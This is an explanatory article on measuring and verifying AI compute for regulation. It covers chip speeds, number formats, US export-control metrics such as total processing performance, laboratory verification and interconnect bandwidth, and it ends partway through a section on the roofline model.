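# Measuring and Verifying AI Compute: Chip Speed, Interconnect Bandwidth and Reporting Rules

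## What AI compute is and how rules use it

In AI policy, "compute" means either the calculating capacity of a set of chips or the amount of calculation done with them. Governments have started to set legal thresholds for it. The United States restricts exports of AI chips above a certain performance, and under the European Union's AI Act, a company that trains a model using more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) has extra duties. Some researchers also want countries to declare how many AI chips they hold and outsiders to check the declarations. These rules and proposals depend on a few measurements that are easy to confuse, partly because two of them have nearly the same name.

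### What an AI chip does

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in tables called matrices. To produce an answer, a computer turns the input into numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another, with other steps in between. The multiplications make up most of the computation. Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of many smaller products, so the chip repeatedly multiplies a pair of numbers and adds the result to a running total. Each multiplication or addition is one operation. An operation on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions and for very large or small values, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

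Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes roughly 137 billion operations (2 × 4,096³), because the result contains about 16.8 million numbers and each is the sum of 4,096 products. None of these numbers depends on any other, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units can work on many of them at the same time. Graphics processors (GPUs) already had that design. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) trace the current era of AI to 2010–2012, when researchers first trained neural networks on GPUs. Later chips have dedicated units for matrix multiplication, such as the "Tensor Cores" in Nvidia's H100, which Nvidia (2022) described as specialized for multiplying matrices and adding up the results.

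The H100 is no longer Nvidia's fastest chip, but analysts still count hardware in it: an "H100-equivalent" is as much hardware as has the peak speed of one H100. In the datasheet Nvidia gives these figures for the SXM version, the one for large servers:

| Property | H100 SXM |
|---|---|
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers | about 989 trillion operations per second |
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers | about 1,979 trillion operations per second |
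| Memory | 80 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth (chip to its own memory) | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| Interconnect bandwidth (chip to chip, over Nvidia's NVLink) | 900 gigabytes per second, both directions together |
| Power | up to 700 watts |

Nvidia prints speeds twice as high and notes in a footnote that they assume "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the multiplications if half the numbers in one matrix are zeros in a set pattern. Most training doesn't use sparsity, so the halved figures are more sensible to use. They are still peak speeds. In real work, a chip spends part of its time waiting for data and achieves only a share of its peak, known as its utilization.

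A chip's speed means little unless you know how many bits each number uses, as the two speeds in the table show. Going from 16 bits to 8 makes each number less precise, halves the storage it needs and doubles the speed. US export rules account for this by multiplying speed by bit length to get a score called total processing performance (TPP).

Either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth can limit a chip, depending on the job. At peak speed, an H100 does the 137 billion operations above in about 0.14 milliseconds, and it needs only about 0.03 milliseconds to move the three matrices, some 100 megabytes, to and from memory. If the second matrix is replaced with a single column of numbers, the arithmetic takes only about 0.03 microseconds, but the chip still needs 10 microseconds to read the whole first matrix, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

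### Training, inference and clusters

Training sets a model's parameters. In rough terms, the computer trains a language model by running a batch of text through it to predict each next word, calculating how each parameter should change to improve the predictions, adjusting all the parameters slightly, and repeating with the next batch. Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone types a question, the chips run it through the parameters, which no longer change.

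A training run takes far more calculation than a single answer, but a popular model produces an enormous number of answers. Sastry and colleagues concluded in early 2024 that most AI compute already went to producing answers, which is called inference. They cite older estimates from Google, which put inference at 60% of the energy its machine learning used from 2019 to 2021, and from Amazon's cloud business, which put it at 90% of its workload. A figure for training compute therefore covers only part of a company's chip use.

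The largest training run publicly known as of mid-2026 was for xAI's model Grok 4. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5×10^26 operations. At peak 16-bit speed, one H100 would take about 16,000 years to perform that many operations, and 100,000 H100s would take about two months.

A model of that class also wouldn't fit on one chip. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, the full memory of 25 H100s, and training needs a good deal more memory for working data. Developers therefore split both the model and the text across many chips. Chips that hold different parts of the model pass intermediate results to one another within every step. Chips that work on different batches of text have to combine their corrections before the next step, or their copies of the model would stop matching. These exchanges happen many thousands of times in a run, and chips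 with slow links sit idle for much of it. For this reason, Nvidia sells networking along with its chips. NVLink connects GPUs directly, and InfiniBand carries data between servers.

A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one task in this way. Inference is less demanding than training. Sastry and colleagues guessed that a single copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips. A popular service needs thousands because it runs many copies, but the copies exchange little data with each other.

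### Speeds and amounts

A rule can apply to any of four quantities: a chip's speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s); its bandwidth to memory and to other chips, in bytes per second; a cluster's total speed, which is the sum of its chips' speeds; and the total number of operations (FLOP) in a training run.

FLOP/s relates to FLOP as kilometers per hour relate to kilometers. To get from one to the other, multiply by time:

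10^20 operations per second × 10^6 seconds = 10^26 operations

A training run at 10^20 operations per second for a million seconds (about 11.6 days) would need roughly 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, or half as many at 8 bits. If the chips averaged 40% of peak, the same number of operations would take 29 days.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, set reporting thresholds of 10^20 operations per second for clusters and 10^26 training operations for models. The two thresholds can cover different companies. A firm with a cluster a tenth as fast as the threshold could reach 10^26 operations by running it at peak speed for 116 days. A firm whose cluster meets the threshold might use it to answer chatbot questions and never train a model.

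Computing speed is easy to confuse with the total amount of computation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an A100, the H100's predecessor, does 1.9×10^20 operations if it runs for a week at its peak of 312 trillion per second. That total is numerically close to the cluster threshold, but the threshold is a speed, and a cluster at that speed does as many operations in two seconds. Many papers and datasheets add to the confusion by writing "FLOPS" for speed and "FLOPs" for amount. Heim and Koessler recommend plain "FLOP" for the amount.

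AI hardware has meanwhile outgrown the order's thresholds. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus, the largest AI data center in May 2026, had the computing power of about 760,000 H100 chips, and found that the computing power of the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If all of Prometheus could work on one run at peak speed, it would pass 10^26 operations in about a day and a half.

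### Limits, reporting triggers and declared quantities

Some rules use a measure of compute as a limit. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, has required a license to send the most capable AI chips to China. Whether a chip needs a license depends on technical properties such as its total processing performance (TPP). Sellers have to know this before shipping, so the measure must depend on the chip itself and not on how the buyer later uses it. Such a limit also gives manufacturers a reason to design chips that fall just below it.

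In some rules, a compute threshold only triggers duties such as reporting. Under the EU AI Act, a provider may train a model with more than 10^25 operations but must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. Heim and Koessler think training compute should be used this way, as an "initial filter" that picks out the few models worth a closer look. They would then base precautions on tests of the model itself. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they pose.

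A compute threshold used as a filter doesn't have to be exact. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for counting the operations in a training run, but argue that the exact method isn't critical when training compute grows about fourfold every year. That seems fair for the industry as a whole, but the method matters more to a developer whose planned run falls on either side of a 10^25 threshold depending on the count, with 0.9×10^25 operations by one method and 1.1×10^25 by another.

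The third use is verification, which so far exists more in proposals than in law. A company or country declares a quantity, such as the number of chips it owns or the operations it has used for training, and someone who has no reason to trust it checks the figure. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips along these lines, and note that arms control treaties have often depended on such checks. A datasheet is not enough, because the inspector also needs evidence that no chips were left undeclared.

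Precision also matters more here. If a country declares 500,000 H100s and inspectors can confirm the number to within 20%, the margin of error is 100,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26-operation training run in under two weeks at peak speed.

The quantities constrain one another, which helps the inspector. A cluster can have done no more computation than its peak speed multiplied by its running time, so anyone who knows the chips and the dates can calculate an upper limit on the compute used in the training run, even without seeing the model.

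### Why regulators chose hardware

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, which governments could in principle try to regulate. Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argue that chips are the easiest input to govern. Chips are physical objects, so while one company uses a chip's capacity, no one else can, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

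Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. By the same paper's estimate, servers with 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, before cooling and networking. At that rate, the 101,000 chips in the earlier example would need close to 130 megawatts. Chips are easier to measure than talent, because they can be counted and each model has known specifications.

Few firms make, design and own most AI chips, so a regulator could also monitor most of the world's AI hardware by dealing with a dozen companies. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that chips designed by Nvidia accounted for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft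 and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

These arguments concern chips, and the case for counting the operations in a training run is somewhat different. A developer can estimate the count before training starts, so duties can apply before a model exists. A finished model is harder to contain because it can be stolen and a copy runs on relatively few chips. The count also rises with the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming what they call an optimistic rental price. Those costs keep small firms and universities out of scope, but not permanently, because they also report that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

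Training compute is weakest as a measure of danger, which is what regulators ultimately care about. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer errors on the training task, models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

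The case for chips is also somewhat optimistic. Sastry and colleagues write in their summary that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". Measuring it is fairly easy, but their main text is more guarded about verification. An owner might put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and even when a site is in plain view, a regulator can't see which models run there. To find out, the regulator needs the owner to monitor the work and report on it, and most data centers also run plenty of work unrelated to AI.

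## How a chip's speed is measured

A chip's peak speed is the number of arithmetic units on it, multiplied by the operations each unit completes per clock cycle and by the clock rate (cycles per second), so it can be calculated without running the chip. Agreeing on what counts as an operation is harder. The US government changed its definition in 2006, 2022 and 2023.

### From clock cycles to peak speed

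The arithmetic units of Nvidia's H100 sit in 132 identical blocks. At the chip-design conference Hot Chips, Tirumala and Wong (2024) of Nvidia gave the output of one block as 2,048 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle with 16-bit numbers. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication together with the addition of its product to the running total. The circuit does both at once, but chip makers count two operations. In one cycle the whole chip therefore does

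132 × 2,048 × 2 = 540,672 operations

The H100's 16-bit peak is 989.5 trillion operations per second, so its clock must run at about 1.83 billion cycles per second (1.83 gigahertz).

The same calculation shows why a newer chip is faster. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's, has 148 blocks, and each does 4,096 multiply-accumulates per cycle. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who publishes notes on hardware, lists its 16-bit peak as 2,250 trillion operations per second at 1,000 watts, which is 2.27 times the H100's peak. Most of the gain comes from each block doing twice as much per cycle. Most of the rest comes from having 12% more blocks, since the clock is only about 1% faster.

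### Shorter numbers

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that holds its digits. The standard 16-bit format uses 1 bit for the sign, 5 for the exponent and 10 for the fraction. A common 8-bit format has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, and the usual 4-bit format has 2 and 1. A number in that 4-bit format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these.

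Short numbers take much less work to multiply. As in long multiplication, a multiplier multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. The 16-bit format has 11 binary digits to multiply (10 stored and one implied), which makes 121 small products. The 8-bit format has 4, which makes 16 products, less than a seventh as many. The gain in speed is smaller because the chip also has to bring the numbers to the multipliers, and wires that carry one 16-bit number can carry only two 8-bit ones. Designers have mostly settled on doubling the speed each time they halve the length. A Blackwell block does 4,096 multiply-accumulates per cycle at 16 bits, 8,192 at 8 bits and 16,384 at 4 bits.

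Shorter formats are less precise. Tirumala and Wong list rounding errors and a narrow range of values among their problems. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, addresses these by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which brings the storage per number to 4.5 bits. This is why Nvidia puts the memory saving over 8-bit numbers at about 1.8 times rather than 2. Nvidia also reports that, for inference, accuracy is often within about 1% of that with 8-bit numbers. Training is more sensitive to rounding, because each correction to a parameter is tiny compared with the parameter itself and can be rounded away.

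A change in number format can make a new chip look faster than it is. Nvidia describes its B300, an updated Blackwell chip, as 7.5 times as fast as the H100. This figure compares the B300's 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits with the H100's roughly 2,000 trillion at 8 bits, since the H100 has no 4-bit mode. At 8 bits, the B300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, and moving to 4 bits triples its speed. A company gets the full gain only if it can run its model at 4 bits.

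### Sparsity

Sparsity, the shortcut behind Nvidia's doubled speeds, produces a second kind of inflated figure. It requires at least two of every four consecutive numbers in one of the matrices to be zero. The chip stores the other two and their positions, picks out the matching numbers from the second matrix, and does two multiplications instead of four. Nvidia counts all four in the advertised speed.

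To benefit, a developer has to set half of a model's parameters to zero in this pattern and usually train the model further to recover lost accuracy. The chip can't reach the advertised speed on an ordinary "dense" matrix, which has no such pattern of zeros.

Nvidia advertises a server with eight B300 chips as doing 72,000 trillion operations per second for training and 144,000 trillion for inference, or 9,000 trillion and 18,000 trillion per chip. The per-chip figures match the speeds Lockwood lists for this version of the B300 at 8 and 4 bits with sparsity. Without sparsity, the chip does 4,500 trillion at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. The server equals 18 H100s when both are measured at 8 bits without sparsity, but someone who divided its advertised 72,000 trillion by the H100's 989.5 trillion would conclude that it equals 73.

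### Total processing performance

An export rule needs one score per chip, and the score shouldn't jump whenever a manufacturer adds a shorter format. BIS defines TPP in a technical note to 3A090, the entry for AI chips on the US list of controlled goods. As printed in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

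MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. It is multiplied by 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied, even if the chip keeps the running total in a longer format, as chips often do.

BIS uses a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which it assumes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its published material. For chips that also offer sparsity, BIS counts only the dense speed. If a chip handles several bit lengths with different scores, its TPP is the highest score.

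For the H100, the result is 15,832 at both 16 bits (989.5 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8). The table adds the two Blackwell chips, using Lockwood's figures for the 1,000-watt B200 and for a version of the B300 that draws up to 1,400 watts. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity.

| | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 989.5 | 2,250 | 2,500 |
| × 16 | 15,832 | 36,000 | 40,000 |
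| Speed at 8 bits | 1,979 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| × 8 | 15,832 | 36,000 | 40,000 |
| Speed at 4 bits | none | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| × 4 | – | 36,000 | 60,000 |
| **TPP** | **15,832** | **36,000** | **60,000** |

The B200's raw speed quadruples when the bit length drops from 16 to 4, but its score stays at 36,000. This is because the score weights speed by bit length, and designers usually double a chip's speed when they halve the length.

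Nvidia's B300 triples its speed between 8 and 4 bits instead of doubling it, so the 4-bit figure alone sets the chip's TPP, which is 50% higher than at the longer formats. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, Nvidia sacrificed performance with 8-bit integers and 64-bit numbers to make 4-bit arithmetic faster. Lockwood's tables put the B300's speed with 8-bit integers at 165 trillion operations per second, against 4,500 trillion for the B200. Using the highest score is sensible for a regulator worried about the most a chip can do, but it makes TPP a poor guide to how two chips compare on a particular job.

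It is also unclear exactly what "all processing units" covers. Besides its Tensor Cores, the H100 has general-purpose units with a peak of about 67 trillion operations per second at 32 bits. Adding them would bring its TPP to 17,976. Analysts normally leave them out, and the US government seems to do the same. A US tariff note of January 2026, which the customs broker GOMSA (2026) reproduces, uses the TPP formula and covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. This appears to describe Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processor and faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls within the TPP range only if the general-purpose units are left out, which gives it a TPP of 15,832 instead of 17,976.

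### Performance density

TPP is a score for one chip, so a manufacturer could lower it by making smaller chips and selling more of them. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, and a buyer could put the four side by side. When BIS (2023) introduced TPP, it added a second measure to close off this workaround:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

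A die is a single piece of silicon, and a packaged chip may contain several. The applicable area, in square millimeters, is the total area of all logic dies made with a "non-planar" process, in which transistors stand up from the surface as fins or stacked sheets instead of lying flat. Manufacturers of advanced chips adopted such transistors about a decade ago. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Each of the four small chips would have the same density.

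Only non-planar logic counts toward the area, so memory dies are excluded and a designer can't lower the density by packing cheap, older planar silicon next to the processor. Making the processor itself larger than necessary does lower the density, since all of its area counts, but area on an advanced process is expensive.

### Earlier official measures

The oldest of the US measures, Composite Theoretical Performance, was in use for more than a decade before 2006. Its unit was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It also weighted operations by length, but more gently. BIS (2006) prints the factor as

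L = 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96)

An operation on 64-bit numbers counts in full, one on 16-bit numbers counts as half, and one on 4-bit numbers still counts as 0.375. With these weights, the B200 would score 1,125 trillion at 16 bits, 1,875 trillion at 8 bits and 3,375 trillion at 4 bits, so changing only the number format from 16 to 4 bits would triple its score.

The measure included the links between processors too. Each additional processor counted for less than the first, from 75% down to 30% in machines with more than 256, and for less again if its links ran slower than 20 megabytes per second. (The H100's run at 900 gigabytes per second.)

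By 2006 BIS considered the formula hard to calculate and misleading. Cheap processors had gained instructions for handling short numbers in sound and video, which led the formula to overstate their value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. Government reviewers also wanted to distinguish "vector" supercomputers, built to apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, from clusters of ordinary processors that anyone could buy. They considered counting processors and using formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, but found that every alternative raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

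The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (40 at the time) that coordinate their export controls. For each processor, the exporter takes the peak number of additions and multiplications per second on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits. The exporter multiplies that number by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, then adds the results for all the machine's processors to get its APP in "weighted teraflops", or trillions of weighted operations per second. BIS described the 0.3 as a rough approximation of how the two types compared over a range of applications.

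APP counts only operations on 64-bit numbers, which suited nuclear and weather simulations but later made it useless for AI. A processor that can't handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it is at 16-bit operations. Of the two Blackwell chips, the B300 has a higher TPP than the B200 but a much lower APP. In the versions for eight-chip servers, TPP rises from 36,000 for the B200 to 56,000 for the B300, while 64-bit speed falls from 37 trillion operations per second to 1.2 trillion, which cuts APP by a factor of about 30.

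BIS still uses APP for whole computers. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, applicants for a license to export a computer generally had to state its APP in August 2026. One exporter had complained to BIS that the rules for computers were inconsistent with those for AI chips. BIS replied that APP describes many chips together while the newer measure describes a single chip, but it conceded that a product could exceed both limits.

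BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first measure made for AI chips, which multiplies speed by bit length ("bits × TOPS"). In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. TPP uses the same idea, but the 2022 definitions were loose.

- Operations included bitwise and bit-manipulation operations, which are steps such as comparing or shifting bits. One commenter pointed out that this could take in any kind of data processing and asked about routers and switches. BIS answered that it hadn't meant the rule for telecommunications equipment.
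- The bit length was the longest of any input *or output*. The H100 multiplies 16-bit numbers but can add the products to a 32-bit total, so a literal reader could multiply 989.5 by 32 and get 31,664, twice the intended score. With 8-bit inputs and a 32-bit total, the result would be 63,328.
- For simple computing units outside the main processor, BIS counted 2N − 1 operations whenever N inputs updated an output. A multiply-accumulate has three inputs, which would make five operations instead of the usual two.

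Exporters asked BIS for a formula. One wrote that the whole calculation depended on the word "operations", which BIS hadn't defined and the industry used inconsistently. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a guide for practitioners, but decided with its technical advisory committee to simplify the rule's text instead. The result was TPP, which counts only multiply-accumulates and uses only the bit lengths of the numbers multiplied.

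I think the exporters were right and the fix was good for chips that mostly do matrix multiplication. BIS has kept it, and a November 2026 rule on data centers also uses TPP as its unit, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

### Paper speed and measured speed

All of these scores are calculated as if every arithmetic unit did useful work in every cycle. Real chips do less, partly because they have to wait for data. To stay at its 16-bit peak, an H100 has to do about 295 operations for each byte it reads from memory, and many steps in a neural network other than large matrix multiplications do far fewer.

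Power is the other constraint. A circuit uses energy whenever it switches between 0 and 1, and a faster clock means more switching and usually a higher voltage. At its 700-watt limit, an H100 running at peak speed can use about 0.7 trillionths of a joule for each 16-bit operation. If the operations need more energy than that, the chip lowers its clock rate to stay within the limit. It does the same if it gets too hot, so an identical chip can be slower in a badly cooled server.

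A chip's peak speed depends on how much power the customer supplies. Lockwood gives 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for a B200 that draws 1,000 watts, while Tom's Hardware gives 10,000 trillion for one that draws 1,200 watts. The extra 20% of power raises the speed by 11% and the TPP from 36,000 to 40,000, with no change to the silicon. BIS's instruction to use the highest claimed value suggests 40,000 for both, although the note doesn't cover this case.

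Even the numbers in the matrices affect a chip's measured speed. Multiplying matrices full of zeros switches few circuits, so the chip stays cooler and can hold a higher clock rate than it could with random numbers. Anyone who reports a measured speed should therefore also report the test data, the size of the matrices, the cooling and the power setting.

The best-known public tests of AI hardware are the MLPerf benchmarks, run by the industry group MLCommons. In the training tests, companies measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. In the inference tests, they measure how many requests a system can answer per second, often with a limit on the delay. These results are more useful to a buyer than peak speed, but converting them to operations per second requires an estimate of how many operations the task takes. The converted figure also reflects the software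 and the network as much as the chip. Better software can improve a chip's MLPerf result without changing its TPP, which is a good reason not to write an export limit in terms of MLPerf.

### What a laboratory can establish

TPP is based on the manufacturer's own claims, so a regulator may want someone else to check them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has required this for certain chips bound for China since January 2026. An independent laboratory must confirm that a chip's TPP, bandwidths and memory capacity are at or below the values the exporter declared.

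Speed tests can catch a manufacturer that exaggerates a chip's speed, but they are poorly suited to catching one that understates it, which is the concern here. If a laboratory runs a large matrix multiplication at 900 trillion operations per second, it has shown that the chip can do at least 900 trillion. The result doesn't rule out 1,200 trillion with other software, more power or a faster clock.

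To find an upper limit, the laboratory has to go back to the multiplication at the start of this section. It can work out the operations per cycle by running short sequences of instructions and counting the cycles they take. It can also count the active blocks. It is harder to tell whether the limits on active blocks and clock rate are permanent. The H100's full design has 144 blocks, but Nvidia switches off 12, mainly so that it can still sell chips with a few defects. With all 144 working and the clock rate unchanged, the TPP would be about 17,270. If the manufacturer disables blocks or caps the clock by burning out tiny fuses on the chip, the owner is very unlikely to be able to undo it. If the limit is only a setting in the chip's control software, the owner may be able to remove it, and a test of the chip as delivered would not reveal that possibility.

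The laboratory can check a chip's declared speed against its power use. Exporters must also declare the chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP. Suppose a company declares half the H100's speed for a chip made with the same technology, and the laboratory finds that the chip's power supply circuits can handle 700 watts. At 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation, the declared speed would need only about 350 watts, so the laboratory would have reason to look for hidden capacity. The gap would be suggestive at best, because memory and links also use power.

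BIS lets the laboratory test a representative sample of each batch. For a large shipment, the strength of this evidence depends on the number of chips tested and hardly at all on the shipment's size. If a share *p* of the chips is faster than declared, a random sample of *n* chips misses all of them with a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faster chip, the laboratory needs to test 59 chips if 5% are faster than declared, and 299 if only 1% are. These figures hold only if the laboratory picks the chips itself and its test can recognize a faster one.

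When BIS doesn't trust a chip designer's figures, it can judge the chip by its transistor count. Contract manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest export category. Under the 2025 text, one way to rebut this presumption was to attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The manufacturer may estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the most transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. BIS acknowledges that this estimate can be well above the true count, but because it assumes the maximum density, any chip with an estimate below the limit does meet it. In close cases, the manufacturer can count the transistors from the design file.

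A transistor count is harder to fake than a datasheet, because the manufacturer has the design and makes the silicon, but it is only loosely related to speed. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and about 200 points of TPP per billion. The B300 has 208 billion and nearly 290 points per billion, mostly because Nvidia devoted more of its transistors to 4-bit arithmetic.

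## How fast chips exchange data, and why it matters

How long a chip waits for data depends on bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second, and on latency, the delay before the data starts to arrive. Bandwidth falls and latency rises as the data comes from farther away.

### From a chip's own memory to another site

A chip's fastest connection is to the memory chips beside it in the same package, from which it reads parameters and working data. NVLink, which connects the chip to others in the same server or rack, is several times slower. Data going to another server usually travels over a standard connector called PCIe to a network adapter, then over InfiniBand or Ethernet cables through one or more switches.

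The table gives the bandwidth per chip, in gigabytes per second, for the H100, the B300 in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and Rubin. The figures for NVLink and the network count one direction only. Nvidia began shipping the Rubin generation in autumn 2026, according to TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. The H100's network speed comes from SemiAnalysis' *100,000 H100 Clusters*, the B300's from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, and Rubin's from WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*.

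| | H100 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own memory | 3,350 | 8,000 | 19,200 |
| NVLink | 450 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Chips that NVLink joins | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| Network to other servers | 50 | 100 | 200 |

An H100 can therefore read its own memory 67 times as fast as it can send data to another server.

There is no standard bandwidth per chip between sites, because operators buy fiber capacity for the whole site. Distance mostly adds cost. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, the cheapest optical transceivers (the devices that turn electrical signals into light) reach about 50 meters. Those that reach 500 meters to 2 kilometers can cost 2.5 times as much, and those for longer distances more than ten times as much. If 50,000 H100s at one site share 100 long-distance links to another site, each carrying 800 gigabits per second, each chip gets 0.2 gigabytes per second, 1/250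 of its bandwidth inside the data center.

### How to read a bandwidth figure

Makers of network equipment quote bandwidth in bits, while chipmakers usually use bytes, which are eight times as large. A 400-gigabit-per-second adapter therefore carries 50 gigabytes per second. Even specialists confuse the two units. StorageReview lists Rubin's network adapter at "1.6 TB/s" (terabytes per second), while WWT, which reprints Nvidia's own text, gives 1.6 terabits per second.

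Comparing a bandwidth figure that counts both directions with one that counts only one causes an error of a factor of two. Nvidia's figure of 900 gigabytes per second for the H100's NVLink adds up both directions, but a network adapter's 400 gigabits per second, or 50 gigabytes, is for each direction. The H100's NVLink carries 450 gigabytes per second each way, so it is 9 times as fast as the network connection, while dividing 900 by 50 wrongly gives 18. The B200's NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second each way, so 18 is the correct ratio for that chip with the same adapter.

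Some bandwidth figures describe a single link, and others describe a whole rack. One NVLink connection on a B200 carries 50 gigabytes per second each way, and the chip has 18 of them, for a total of 1.8 terabytes per second counting both directions. The 130 terabytes per second that Nvidia quotes for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips is 72 times that total, rounded.

Engineers measure how much data can cross a large network by its bisection bandwidth. They divide the network in half at its narrowest point and add up the bandwidth of the links between the halves. The sum of the chips' own bandwidths is a poor guide to this figure. Eight H100s have a combined NVLink bandwidth of 7.2 terabytes per second, but Nvidia gives their bisection bandwidth as 3.6 terabytes per second, because only four chips can send from each half. Even that is the best possible case, in which every chip can use its full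 speed across the cut.

In larger networks, chips often can't all send data at their adapters' full speed at once. The switches form layers, and an operator can save money by installing fewer links going up from a switch than going down. *14 Collectives*, a set of university lecture slides by Jia, calls the ratio of downward to upward links the blocking factor. With a factor of 4, chips with 400-gigabit-per-second adapters get only 100 gigabits per second each when they all send through the upper layer at once. An inspector would need the cabling plan or a test of the whole network to find this limit, because chip and adapter datasheets don't show it.

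The slowest part of a path also limits the rest. *GPU Network Constants* puts the PCIe connection of an A100 at 31.5 gigabytes (252 gigabits) per second each way, so a 400-gigabit adapter using it would run at little more than 60% of its speed. Even without such a bottleneck, a link doesn't quite reach its advertised rate. The acceptance test in AMD's *RDMA and RCCL Benchmarking* passes a 400-gigabit adapter if it averages at least 370 gigabits per second. For the H100's NVLink, *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) reports about 370 gigabytes per second out of 450 when chips combine their results.

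Advertised figures can change too. At the end of October 2026, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia had quietly edited Rubin's specifications. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, Nvidia cut memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second and two-way NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3, but left computing speed unchanged. In the eight-chip server, memory bandwidth fell further to about 16 terabytes per second per chip. A rule that relies on the manufacturer's highest claim has to specify the chip version and datasheet edition.

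The same revision raised the rack's network bandwidth from 28.8 to 32.4 terabytes per second, possibly only because Nvidia changed what it counts. Each of the rack's 18 trays also has an 800-gigabit-per-second BlueField processor, which handles storage and security traffic. Counted in both directions, these processors add 3.6 terabytes per second, which is exactly the increase.

### The roofline model

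To tell whether a job will run at a chip's arithmetic speed or at the speed of its memory, engineers use the roofline model. Austin and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind explain it in *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, an online textbook. They divide the number of operations in a job by the number of bytes it has to move. The highest speed the chip can reach on that job is then

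the smaller of (peak speed) and (operations per byte × bandwidth)

This limit rises with the number of operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays flat. For the H100, it levels off at 295 operations per byte (989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second). The same division gives 206 for the H200 and 292 for the B200, according to *GPU Network Constants*.

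The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits, has 15% of the H100's peak speed but 119% of its memory bandwidth. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 4 terabytes per second from memory, so its bend is at 37 operations per byte. The table shows each chip's peak speed in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

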